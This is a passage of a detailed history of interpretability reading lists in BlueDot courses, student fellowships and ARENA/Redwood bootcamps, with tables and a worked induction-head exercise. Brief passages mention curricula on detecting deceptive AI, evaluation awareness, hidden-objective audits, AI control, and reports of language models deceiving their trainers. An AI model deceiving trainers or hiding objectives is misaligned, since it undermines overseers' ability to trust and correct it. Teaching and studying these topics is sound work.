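The lists most likely conflict because BlueDot changed the unit during 2023 and its page shows the later version. The facilitator's list fits between the other two. It includes *Feature Visualization* and the chess paper, as Ngo's late 2022 core readings did, and also linear probes, which are on BlueDot's page but weren't on Ngo's list. *Feature Visualization* was therefore probably still core in the first quarter of 2023 and became optional later that year. Anyone relying on the BlueDot page alone would date that change too early.

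BlueDot's page also lists *Toy Models* twice, as core and as optional. Nine of the page's eleven optional entries, including *Toy Models*, were already optional on Ngo's list, so someone may have made it core and forgotten to delete the old entry. Or BlueDot may have required an excerpt and recommended the rest. The reading times give this some support, because at the earlier estimates *Zoom In*, *Toy Models*, linear probes and the GPT post already add up to two hours, leaving no time for the post on evaluations. In either case participants had to read at least part of *Toy Models*, so it counts as core.

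### The advanced course

Three of Ngo's optional papers from late 2022 are missing from the 2023 page: *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, *Interpretability in the Wild* and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. All three were core readings in BlueDot's more advanced "201" course. BlueDot may have moved the harder papers there.

BlueDot Impact's unit page, *Interpretability (201)*, lists six core readings that take 3 hours and 40 minutes in total, starting with *Toy Models*. The others are the three papers from Ngo's list, an analysis of "grokking" (a network's sudden shift from memorising its training examples to solving new ones) and the paper on editing facts in GPT. Neither the core readings nor the three optional ones include any Distill articles.

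*A Mathematical Framework* was optional here too, even though BlueDot had nearly twice as much reading time as in the introductory unit and participants who presumably knew more machine learning. The paper is not core on any surviving list for the course.

The page has no date, but it lists *Interpretability in the Wild*, which appeared in November 2022, so this version can't be much older than the 2023 introductory course.

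### The version with the most Anthropic research

Two participants' notes preserve a later introductory version. Both cover four texts in the same order: an overview of mechanistic interpretability, *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. These were probably the core readings, because two people choosing from a long optional list would be unlikely to pick the same texts in the same order.

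This version can't be older than October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. It must also predate the last version of the Alignment course, in which *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* were optional. It is most likely from the March 2024 run, although June 2024 is possible. BlueDot Impact's *AI alignment March 2024 retro* gives "Early 2024" and "April 2024" as former names for the March run, so reading lists with those labels belong to the same run.

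The participants may have taken the course at different times. One headed the overview "Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability" and the other "What is Mechanistic Interpretability". BlueDot's next list includes texts with both titles, so they may have read different overviews. But the second participant also shortened *Zoom In* to "An Introduction to Circuits", so it is just as plausible that they reworded the overview's title.

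Three of the four texts are from Distill or Transformer Circuits, the highest share in any version. The sequence follows the history of the research, so a participant who read all three would have traced the problem of superposition from 2020 to 2023. The three were a lot of difficult reading, since Ngo had allowed an hour for only part of *Toy Models*.

### The last Alignment course and the fast track

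In the last version of the Alignment course, *Zoom In* was the only core reading from either publication. BlueDot Impact's *Mechanistic interpretability* has five core texts, again with a total time of two hours:

1. *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*
2. *Zoom In*
3. *Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*
4. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*
5. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*

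The third text is a blog post in which Scott Alexander explains Anthropic's work on superposition and sparse autoencoders to general readers. BlueDot thus kept the subject of *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* when it demoted the articles. This was a partial return to the 2021 course, in which participants apparently read Hubinger's summary of Olah's views and could skip Olah's own article.

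The last two texts are about whether interpretability makes AI safer. The longlist collects ways it might, and the final text argues against nearly all of them. In earlier versions, this question came up mainly in the discussion, apart from Hubinger's summary in early 2022. Two of the five core texts now addressed it, in a unit no longer than the one in 2023.

The optional list grew to 21 texts. Four were from Transformer Circuits (*Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the induction heads paper), and one, *Multimodal Neurons*, was from Distill. *Feature Visualization*, *Thread: Circuits* and *A Mathematical Framework*, all optional in 2023, were dropped. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a core reading in late 2022 and 2023, became optional.

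This list includes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so it dates from May 2024 at the earliest. In May 2025, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, the course still ran for eight weeks, each with two to three hours of readings and exercises and a two-hour video session, followed by a four-week project. TAISI used a near copy that autumn, with mechanistic interpretability in Week 6, as in BlueDot's original.

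BlueDot also offered a fast track. In December 2025 its interpretability unit, *Understanding how AI systems "think"*, took 1 hour and 40 minutes in total and had four core readings: the overview, the longlist, Alexander's post and *Zoom In*. The unit required the case for interpretability, but the main text arguing against it had become optional.

*Zoom In* had moved from second place to last. Participants who followed the order on the page read about sparse autoencoders before reading the article that introduces features and circuits. The overview may have prepared them for this. But anyone who ran out of time was most likely to miss *Zoom In*, the only research article among the four. The fast track had nothing from Transformer Circuits, even as optional reading.

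### Technical AI Safety in 2026

BlueDot's 2026 course, Technical AI Safety, spreads interpretability over two parts of a unit called "Understanding AI". Neither part includes a Distill article.

The introductory part, BlueDot Impact's *How does AI think?*, had four core items in July 2026:

- *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, a video
- *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*
- *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*
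- *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*

BlueDot allotted 35 minutes to all four combined, the same time Ngo had given *Zoom In* alone. Alexander's post had become optional, alongside four other texts. At least three of these are sceptical of interpretability, including *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

In April 2026, the more applied part, BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability in practice*, had five core readings and took one hour in total. The core readings covered probing classifiers, monitoring a model's written reasoning, models deliberately trained to misbehave, probes that detect hallucinations, and audits for hidden objectives. The only Transformer Circuits articles in either part, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, were optional.

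The 2023 course assigned the original research paper on linear probes. The topic returned in the 2026 course, which instead assigned an explainer, *What are probing classifiers and can they help us understand what's happening inside AI models?* BlueDot had made a similar change for superposition, keeping the topic but replacing the research paper with an introduction.

The two parts of the unit add up to 95 minutes, the same as Ngo's interpretability week in late 2022. Distill and Transformer Circuits articles took up 65 of those minutes in 2022 and none in 2026. The 2026 total combines copies made three months apart, so BlueDot may have changed one part in the meantime.

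*Zoom In* counts as dropped only if BlueDot regards Technical AI Safety as a continuation of the Alignment course. A dash in the table below means only that an article is absent from a list.

### The reasons the organisers gave

BlueDot's unit pages list only titles and total times, with no explanation of the choices. In late 2022, Ngo explained what each core reading contributed to its week, but didn't say there why Hubinger's summary had become optional. The reasons the organisers did publish are about the structure of the course.

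For the June 2024 run, BlueDot Impact removed Week 0, the optional introduction to machine learning. According to its *June 2024 alignment course updates*, Week 0 had "added a lot of confusion" because participants mixed it up with the icebreaker session in the same week. An undated BlueDot list that includes a "Week 0" is therefore probably from a run before June 2024.

BlueDot added a new session 5 in the same run, which made the course a week longer. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, thought the extra week might explain why attendance at session 8 fell from 71% in March to 67% in June. The share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50% over the same period. BlueDot changed several things at once, so neither change can be attributed to the interpretability readings.

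General dissatisfaction with the readings is unlikely to explain the changes after March 2024. Jones (2024) wrote in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the resources, exercises and session activities were "on the whole very well liked". If the participants' notes accompanying *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* are from that run, BlueDot demoted both articles after a well-received course. Participants may still have disliked these two articles, since an overall verdict can hide complaints about single texts.

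Interpretability once shared a week of the course with agent foundations, the theoretical research that includes *Embedded Agents*. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* observed that BlueDot had removed agent foundations from what was then the latest version. Interpretability stayed in the course throughout, though the articles representing it changed.

### Status of each article

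In the table, "2021 copy" is the adapted list, "Q1 2023" is the facilitator's list and "2024 notes" is the version in the two participants' notes. A question mark means the article was not core but may have been optional, and "adv." means the facilitator marked it as advanced. An empty cell means the article came out, or probably came out, after the list. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlases* have no row because no version includes them.

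| Article | 2021 copy | Early 2022 | Late 2022 | Q1 2023 | 2023 page | "201" | 2024 notes | Last Alignment | Fast track | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | – | ? | core | core | optional | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Zoom In* | optional | core | core | core | core | – | core | core | core | – |
| *Thread: Circuits* | – | ? | optional | ? | optional | – | ? | – | – | – |
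| *Multimodal Neurons* | – | ? | – | ? | – | – | ? | optional | – | – |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | | | optional | ? | optional | optional | ? | – | – | – |
| *Induction Heads* | | | – | ? | – | – | ? | optional | – | – |
| *Interpretable Bases* | | | core | ? | – | – | ? | – | – | – |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | | | optional | adv. | core | core | core | optional | – | – |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | | | | | | | core | optional | – | – |
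| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | | | | | | | ? | optional | – | optional |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | | | | | | | | – | – | optional |

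## Fellowships run by university student groups

Most student fellowships began with a list by Ngo or BlueDot, then cut and rearranged it to fit a weekly two-hour meeting. By 2025 the lists had diverged. Carnegie Mellon's group assigned *Zoom In* and a blog post about Anthropic's research, while Columbia's discussed two of Anthropic's papers. In summer 2026, MIT's group listed those two papers only as further reading.

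### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The student groups at Harvard (then HAIST, now AISST) and MIT ran an introductory fellowship in autumn 2022. According to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people applied and about 130 joined one of 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the post appeared. Sam Marks, who ran the fellowship, had adapted Ngo's curriculum, and the organisers thought a list written from scratch would probably have been much worse.

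The organisers' biggest change was to move the reading into the meeting. In spring 2022, HAIST had assigned readings to do at home, and some participants rushed through them. In the new format, everyone read one text in silence, discussed it, and went on to the next. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* reports that comprehension and discussion both seemed to improve. The organisers also chose shorter texts that usually took no more than 20 minutes to read, and left out governance, inverse reinforcement learning and the final project.

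When participants read together, the slower readers took about one and a half times as long as the faster ones, so the organisers printed the further readings for people who finished early. Marks also wrote a guide for facilitators with discussion times and advice on which readings to cut if a meeting ran late.

Participants rated the Harvard programme 8.6 out of 10 on average. But about 40% of those who started had left, and only around 65% answered the final survey, so the average probably leaves out many of the people who liked it least.

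The organisers tested texts during the term. If a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, they tried to find a clearer one before the other groups met. Sometimes they deliberately gave different groups different texts. One run of the fellowship could therefore have several reading lists, and a saved copy from that term may show only the last one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* was probably a core reading. The adaptation post uses it as an example of a long or difficult text that groups should pause halfway through to discuss. Such a pause makes sense only if everyone is reading the same text, and participants chose the further readings individually. The paper was optional on Ngo's own list from late 2022, and BlueDot's page doesn't show it as core until 2023. Harvard's organisers and BlueDot exchanged ideas about once a semester, so BlueDot may have adopted the change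 from Harvard's adapted version.

Interpretability came in weeks 7 and 8 of a ten-week programme. Many participants named it as their favourite part, especially circuits, superposition and causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores a fact. The reading on circuits was most likely *Zoom In*, which was core reading on Ngo's list. Many other participants had dropped out by then, and the organisers regretted scheduling the technical material so late. The feedback comes from the people who stayed, who may have been keener on technical work to begin with. It is a reason to try teaching interpretability earlier, but it doesn't show that doing so would have kept the others.

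### How the adaptation spread

The organisers published a version on the AGI Safety Fundamentals website, with eight two-hour meetings, and recommended it to other groups that met in person. By October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local groups, was linking to both Ngo's curriculum and the version with reading in the meeting. Brown University's group, BAIST (2024), used the same format in autumn 2024, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. The format is easy to copy without the readings, so two groups that both read in the meeting may have different reading lists.

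Other groups mixed sources. In a comment on the Harvard and MIT update, an organiser at the University of Southern California wrote that their group had combined Ngo's curriculum with ML Safety Scholars, a course of coding projects and published papers that requires some knowledge of machine learning. The organiser had the impression that students preferred ML Safety Scholars, especially its coding assignments, but the group had not yet collected its survey results. The organiser also thought that Ngo's curriculum made a better case that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

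Harvard's AISST listed four topics in *Technical AI Safety Fellowship* (2024): neural network interpretability, learning from human feedback, goal misgeneralisation (when a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended) and eliciting latent knowledge. CAIAC listed the same four topics, in the same order, for Columbia's spring 2025 fellowship.

By spring 2026, Harvard's AISST had replaced its four topics with a list of five. Expert predictions about AI progress came first, and interpretability had moved to fourth place, described as research into "the inner workings of neural networks". Columbia's CAIAC (2026) still used Harvard's old four topics in its announcement for that summer. The dates suggest that Columbia copied from Harvard, although both could have taken the wording from an earlier text.

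AISST's public pages describe topics and link to the curriculum separately, so they don't show which articles Harvard assigned after 2022. According to *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*, participants in Cambridge in summer 2025 read during a two-hour meeting, while online participants read for about an hour before a one-hour meeting. If both formats used the same list, an interpretability session had time for perhaps two substantial articles.

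The new topics do not show that Harvard dropped any article, because a group can rewrite its web page without changing its reading list. It is therefore unknown whether Harvard's lists from 2024 to 2026 included *Zoom In* or the Transformer Circuits papers.

### Columbia in autumn 2025

Columbia's group covered interpretability in Week 4 of eight, earlier than any of the other fellowships. The participant who wrote *CAIAC Papers Week 4* discussed *Toy Models of Superposition* and then *Towards Monosemanticity*, treating the first as describing a problem (superposition) and the second as offering a solution (sparse autoencoders).

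The pairing works well in a single meeting because the second paper answers a question that the first one raises. It is difficult for newcomers, though, and CAIAC expects participants to know the basics of neural networks and how they are trained.

The group may have skipped *Zoom In* for lack of time. The anonymous *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*, which may be Columbia's, has 95 minutes of core reading for its interpretability week. That would leave 25 minutes for discussion in a two-hour meeting. Without *Zoom In*, the reading falls to 60 minutes, the amount Harvard and Brown planned for. A facilitator who had to cut one of the three texts would have good reason to cut *Zoom In*, since the other two belong together.

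That curriculum assigns *Toy Models* only through the end of section 3, which covers the sharp transition between ignoring a feature and storing it in superposition. The Columbia participant also wrote about three topics from later in the paper: the geometric patterns that features form, calculations on features in superposition, and a possible link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. Either Columbia didn't set the same limit, or the participant read past it or used a summary.

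At the end of the notes, the participant asked whether features would help anyone detect deception or confirm that a model's goals are acceptable, which neither paper was written to answer. The participant also doubted that the benefits for safety would grow as fast as the technique. They saw these limits as a reason for AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if nobody fully understands them. The connection was easy to see because Columbia covered control after these papers, in Week 5.

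### Carnegie Mellon and Toronto

Carnegie Mellon's group, CASI, also read during two-hour meetings. Its opening agenda, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, described the programme as roughly based on BlueDot's course and put interpretability in Week 6 of eight. The session took place on 28 March 2025. CASI's agenda for that day had six items under its core heading, four of them with times:

1. *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* (15 minutes)
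2. *Zoom In* (30 minutes)
3. *Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (25 minutes)
4. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in brackets (10 minutes)
5. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, if time permitted
6. *Theories of Impact for Interpretability*

The first three items are the opening texts of BlueDot's last Alignment course, in the same order. CASI then added recent research. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was optional on BlueDot's list. The fifth item is an Anthropic update on crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can find features shared by two models and features unique to one. The sixth looks like BlueDot's longlist of ways interpretability might make AI safer.

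CASI left out BlueDot's final core text, which argues against nearly all of those ways, but the further readings included an announcement that Google DeepMind was giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The other further reading was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

*Zoom In* took up 30 of the 80 timed minutes (38%) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* took up 10 (13%). Ten minutes is enough time to look at a few features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but far too little to read the paper.

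Lawrence Feng, who led the group, had already read some of the original papers as a participant. His *AI Safety Notes* cover readings from a Carnegie Mellon reading group in 2024, along with other texts he had read. The notes summarise *Toy Models* and have an empty heading for *Towards Monosemanticity*. A year later, his introductory group read *Zoom In* and Scott Alexander's blog post instead. Feng was designing a different course, so the change was not a demotion, but it shows that an organiser can know the research papers and still prefer an explainer for beginners.

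His summary also shows what *Toy Models* demands of a reader. In the central experiment, a small network compresses a list *x* of 20 features into a list *h* of five numbers:

*h* = *Wx*

It then tries to rebuild the original list:

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh + b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* gives one feature's direction in the five-dimensional space. The network keeps the five most important features and ignores the other 15 if it has no ReLU or if every feature is always present. With ReLU, it begins to store more than five as the features become rarer, and some of them share a dimension in opposite pairs.

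ReLU removes the interference between the two features in a pair unless both are present. A participant who has never multiplied a matrix will struggle with these equations but can read *Zoom In* largely through its pictures.

Toronto's group, TAISI, changed much less. It said in autumn 2025 that it had copied BlueDot's Alignment curriculum for ease of access. BlueDot's site may have been part of the reason, since visitors to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, an older interpretability page, need a free account to unlock the full course content.

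Toronto and Carnegie Mellon both put scalable oversight in Week 4, robustness and unlearning in Week 5, interpretability in Week 6 and technical governance in Week 7. Toronto used the last week for ways to contribute to AI safety, while Carnegie Mellon had planned it for AI control.

If Toronto kept BlueDot's interpretability readings, *Zoom In* was its only core text from either publication. The group called its list "almost" a copy of BlueDot's, so individual readings may differ, and Toronto's entries in the table below are less certain than Carnegie Mellon's.

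Copies like this one can keep an article in use after the original course drops it. BlueDot's 2026 course no longer assigns *Zoom In*, but a group using a saved copy of the older list will keep assigning it until one of the group's organisers removes it.

### MIT in 2026

MIT's group, MAIA, moved furthest from the older lists. It teaches interpretability in the sixth of eight weeks, alongside evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do. In spring 2026, MAIA described the session as covering attribution graphs, linear probes, evaluations and alignment auditing (searching a model for hidden goals or other unwanted traits). By summer, it had added natural language autoencoders, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) and the detection of deceptive AI.

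The overview in MAIA's *Week 6* takes the subjects in this order:

1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why understanding the inside of a model matters for safety
2. Anthropic's attribution graphs, and what they have revealed about how leading models work
3. natural language autoencoders, a newer technique for putting into words what a model represents but does not write, including a suspicion that it is being tested
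4. Neel Nanda's view that interpretability won't reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several

The overview is the best available guide to the core readings, although it gives no titles. Amodei's text is probably his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The description of Nanda's text closely matches *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which is an optional reading on BlueDot's 2026 course.

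The text on attribution graphs is probably a short summary, because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is among the further readings. MAIA treated another piece of Anthropic research the same way, recommending *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* and listing the full paper under further reading. A core text could still come from Transformer Circuits, but none of the four subjects fits a Distill article.

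There are eight recommended and fifteen further readings. The further readings start with four papers from Transformer Circuits in order of publication: *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Biology*. The recommended readings include at least one more text from Anthropic's site, *Interpretability Dreams*, a May 2023 essay about what the team hoped its research would lead to. They also include the argument against theories of impact that was a core reading on BlueDot's last Alignment course. Neither group includes anything from Distill.

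MIT's group appears to have moved *Toy Models* from core to further reading at some point in the three and a half years after its 2022 fellowship, where the paper was probably core. The spring and summer 2026 descriptions are too close together to narrow down the date. Both already start with attribution graphs, so the main change came before spring 2026.

MIT's session on how models acquire unintended goals suggests that the organisers keep older texts on the list, but not as core readings. MAIA's *Week 3* includes all seven readings from the corresponding week of the anonymous spring 2025 curriculum, one as recommended reading and six as further reading. The core readings are an explanatory video from 2021 and three reports, from 2024 and 2025, of experiments in which language models deceived their trainers or misbehaved in other ways.

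MIT's recommended and further readings include only two of the seven titles in the anonymous curriculum's interpretability week, *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. They omit *Zoom In*, *Multimodal Neurons* and three technical papers. If MIT's earlier list resembled that curriculum, MIT's organisers removed most of the old interpretability readings, though they usually moved old readings down the page instead.

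MIT's session also has different objectives. By the end of the week, fellows should be able to describe what attribution graphs, probes and natural language autoencoders let researchers discover, name at least one concrete finding about a leading model, and give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. The objectives don't include explaining superposition or tracing a circuit. The session therefore starts with the safety questions that the Columbia participant reached only after reading two technical papers.

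This suits MIT's participants, since MAIA requires no background in AI, whereas Harvard and Columbia ask for some knowledge of machine learning. But someone who doesn't know what a feature is may take each label in an attribution graph as a fact about the model. A facilitator who uses a list like MIT's should explain what features are, and how researchers find and label them, before the group discusses findings.

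### Status of each article

In the table, "core?" means the evidence suggests a core reading but doesn't prove it, and "?" means unknown. Toronto's entries are those of the BlueDot list that it copied almost entirely. In MIT's column, a dash means the article is not among the recommended or further readings and does not match the overview's description of the core readings. An empty cell means the article came out after the list or in the same month. Harvard has no column for 2024 to 2026 because every entry would be unknown.

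| | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Carnegie Mellon, March 2025 | Toronto, autumn 2025 | Columbia, October 2025 | MIT, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in the programme** | Weeks 7 and 8 of 10 | Week 6 of 8 | Week 6 of 8 | Week 4 of 8 | Week 6 of 8 |
| *Feature Visualization* | ? | – | – | ? | – |
| *Zoom In* | core? | core | core | ? | – |
| *Thread: Circuits* | ? | – | – | ? | – |
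| *Multimodal Neurons* | ? | – | optional | ? | – |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | ? | – | – | ? | – |
| *Induction Heads* | ? | – | optional | ? | – |
| *Interpretable Bases* | ? | – | – | ? | – |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | core? | – | optional | core | optional |
| *Interpretability Dreams* | | – | – | ? | optional |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | | – | optional | core | optional |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | | core (in brackets) | optional | ? | optional |
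| *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* | | optional | – | ? | – |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | | | – | ? | optional |

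## Bootcamps and self-study lists

An article can shape a bootcamp without being on its reading list, because participants reproduce part of its research in code. The clearest example is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is not core reading in any surviving version of the AI Safety Fundamentals course, but its work on induction heads became a regular exercise for people who learn interpretability by writing code.

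### MLAB and REMIX

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* described the original plan, which covered PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks), then building transformers, then training them. The plan did not mention interpretability.

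The organisers added several sessions on interpretability before the bootcamp took place. According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, the 28 participants built the image classifier ResNet in the first week and applied interpretability techniques to it. They did the same with the language model GPT-2 in the second week and returned to transformer interpretability in the third. *A Mathematical Framework* came out twelve days before the bootcamp started on 3 January, so it may have influenced the sessions on GPT-2. It is unclear whether it did, because the published schedule lists exercises but not readings.

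In a write-up of favourite topics from MLAB, one participant describes an exercise that uses *Feature Visualization*. The participant tried to generate a picture of a chain from a trained image classifier. Adjusting each pixel separately produced neon noise. The participant then treated the image as a sum of waves, a technique from the Distill article, and adjusted the strength of each wave, scaling down the high-frequency ones. The result was smoother, although the participant admitted that it took imagination to see a chain in it. The participant recommends a Distill article for image models and an Anthropic paper for language models, calling both fantastic, but Redwood may not have assigned either text.

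Participants had little time for papers because they programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped design the curriculum, preferred small programming tasks to reading papers or replicating whole ones, because learners find out much sooner whether they have understood something. In the survey after the first run, many participants said they were surprised by how much they liked this.

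Redwood's next programme, REMIX, was a paid research sprint on mechanistic interpretability, planned for 30 to 50 people in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood Research set aside the first week for training:

- **Monday:** extract the outputs of attention heads and intervene on them
- **Tuesday:** replicate results about induction heads in a small language model
- **Wednesday:** test explanations of those heads with causal scrubbing
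- **Thursday:** replicate results on a model that checks whether brackets balance
- **Friday:** replicate part of the research on indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes the last of these. Given a sentence in which Bob and Alice go to a store and Alice gives an apple to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Bob".

Causal scrubbing is Redwood's method for testing an explanation of a model's behaviour. Suppose someone claims that a head's output depends only on the previous word. A researcher can replace that output with the head's output on a different text that has the same previous word. If the claim is true, the model should predict about as well as before. If its predictions get much worse, the claim is wrong or incomplete. A good result doesn't prove the claim, because the method can only reject explanations.

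In REMIX, the Distill series *Thread: Circuits* was a standard of thoroughness for research on language models. Redwood conceded that its own research on indirect object identification was much less comprehensive than the series' account of curve detection. However, participants did not work on an image model on any of the five days.

Shlegeris also warned that Redwood had chosen behaviours that looked easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching only where the light is good. Redwood's early attempts to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" suggested a huge number of small effects, which he guessed was more typical of language models. The warning is worth passing on when teaching induction heads as a first example, since learners may otherwise expect a neat circuit behind every behaviour.

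### ARENA's early interpretability chapter

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in London, based its curriculum on MLAB and on a self-study course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) reported on its second run, which lasted six weeks in May and June 2023. Transformers and mechanistic interpretability took up eight of the 24 days allotted to the four taught chapters, more than any other subject. Participants built a transformer from scratch and then worked through a selection of interpretability research. Much of this material came from Neel Nanda, a coauthor of *A Mathematical Framework* who later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

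BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* preserves an early version of the chapter and links to ARENA's exercises. The core exercises were building a transformer and finding induction heads. The optional ones covered grokking, indirect object identification, the bracket classifier and superposition, the subject of *Toy Models*. Three of REMIX's training topics reappear in ARENA, but only one of them, induction heads, was a core exercise.

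Participants gave the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. The chapters on reinforcement learning and on training at scale got 6 and 5 for structure. The subject may not explain all of the difference, because the organisers had tested the first two chapters on more people than the last two. The survey was also small, with 16 answers to some questions.

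McDougall and O'Rourke nevertheless thought that mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the programme. They saw good reasons to teach it, including quick feedback and low computing costs, but suspected it was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs offered so much material on it. They planned to give more time to other areas of safety research.

### Finding an induction head

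In the exercise, participants find an induction head in a trained model, work out how it copies earlier text, and test their explanation. The simplest suitable model is a two-layer attention-only transformer, like those Elhage and colleagues studied. Participants use TransformerLens, a programming library that lets them read or change activations while the model runs.

In arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, an adaptation of the ARENA exercise, the learner starts with fifty random tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeats them in the same order. The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If all tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally likely, no model's expected loss on the first copy can be below ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model that can look back and copy has a far lower loss on the second copy.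 Grammar and general knowledge can't explain the improvement, because the tokens are random.

Next, participants look for the heads responsible. In the second copy, the token at position *i* also appeared at *i* − 50, so the token that should come next is at *i* − 49. If *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that a head at position *i* gives to position *j*, participants calculate *a*(*i*, *i* − 49) for each head and average it over the second copy. A clear induction head scores close to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score between 0.01 and 0.02. Averaging *a*(*i*, *i* − 1) instead identifies heads that attend to the previous token.

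These scores show where a head attends but not what it does with the information. *A Mathematical Framework* separates the two. Let *r*(*i*) be the list of numbers that the model holds at position *i*, called the residual stream. Each head reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. A head has four weight matrices, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*, and uses the first two to score every position up to the current one:

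*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*Q r*(*i*)) · (*K r*(*j*)) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the two lists on either side of the dot. The model converts the scores for position *i* into shares *a*(*i*, *j*) that add up to 1. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*) *O V r*(*j*)

The product *QᵀK* therefore determines where the head attends, and *OV* determines what it copies from there.

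One layer isn't enough for an induction head. Suppose a text has mentioned Marta Kowalski and "Marta" has just come up again. In the first layer, the residual stream at "Kowalski" contains information about that word and its position, but not about the word before it, "Marta". A previous-token head in the first layer can add that information. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the exercise, describes the addition as a feature meaning "prev = A".

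The induction head in the second layer compares the current word with these additions. Let *e*(*i*) be the list of numbers that represents the token at position *i* when it enters the model, and let *P* be the *OV* matrix of the previous-token head. The part of the induction head's score that matters is

*e*(*i*)ᵀ *QᵀK P e*(*j* − 1)

In a working induction head, the attention score for position *j* is large when the current token matches the token before *j*. At the second "Marta", the head therefore attends to "Kowalski", and its *OV* matrix raises the probability of that word. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head through *K*.

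Participants then have to test the explanation. *mech-interp-basics*, Yadati's learner's outline of the ARENA exercises, ends with two tests, direct logit attribution and ablation. Direct logit attribution works because the heads' outputs add up. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the model's score for a token is the dot product of a fixed list of numbers *u* with the sum of all the outputs, so a head with output *h* contributes *u · h*. The induction head contributes a lot to the correct token's score. The previous-token head may contribute almost nothing directly, even though the circuit depends on it, because its effect passes through the induction head.

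Ablation can reveal both. Participants set a head's output to zero, run the model again and see how much the loss rises on the second copy. This test can also mislead, because a small rise doesn't prove that the head was doing nothing. When Redwood's researchers removed the circuit they had found for indirect object identification, GPT-2 small still did the task surprisingly well because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate.

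By the end, participants have used the central ideas of *A Mathematical Framework*, though they may not have opened it. The Transformer Circuits Thread has its own exercises for the paper, which work in the opposite direction. Learners first describe an attention head in terms of its matrices, then write down individual weights that make heads carry out a given algorithm. The two sets go well together because learners can recognise an induction head's pattern by running a detector without knowing how weights could produce it, and setting weights by hand doesn't show them whether trained models arrive at anything similar.

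### What ARENA added in 2026

Around the start of March 2026, ARENA released eight new sets of exercises. Each takes one or two days, so together they could take eight to sixteen days, compared with eight days for the whole interpretability chapter in 2023.

| Exercise set | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | Train probes on true and false statements, then try to detect deception |
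| Activation oracles | Question a language model about another model's activations |
| Attribution graphs | Write the code for a graph, then use an existing library |
| Emergent misalignment | Study models that misbehave broadly after narrow training |
| Science of misalignment | Check whether apparent misbehaviour has a harmless explanation |
| Reasoning models | Find the steps in a model's written reasoning that affect its answer |
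| Persona vectors | Find directions for character traits and use them to change behaviour |
| Investigator agents | Build an AI system that tests another one in conversation |

The first three belong to the interpretability chapter. The other five form a new chapter on alignment science, which shifts ARENA's subject from the parts of a model to the ways it might misbehave. Three of those five still draw directly on Anthropic's work, through its alignment science blog, which is separate from the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

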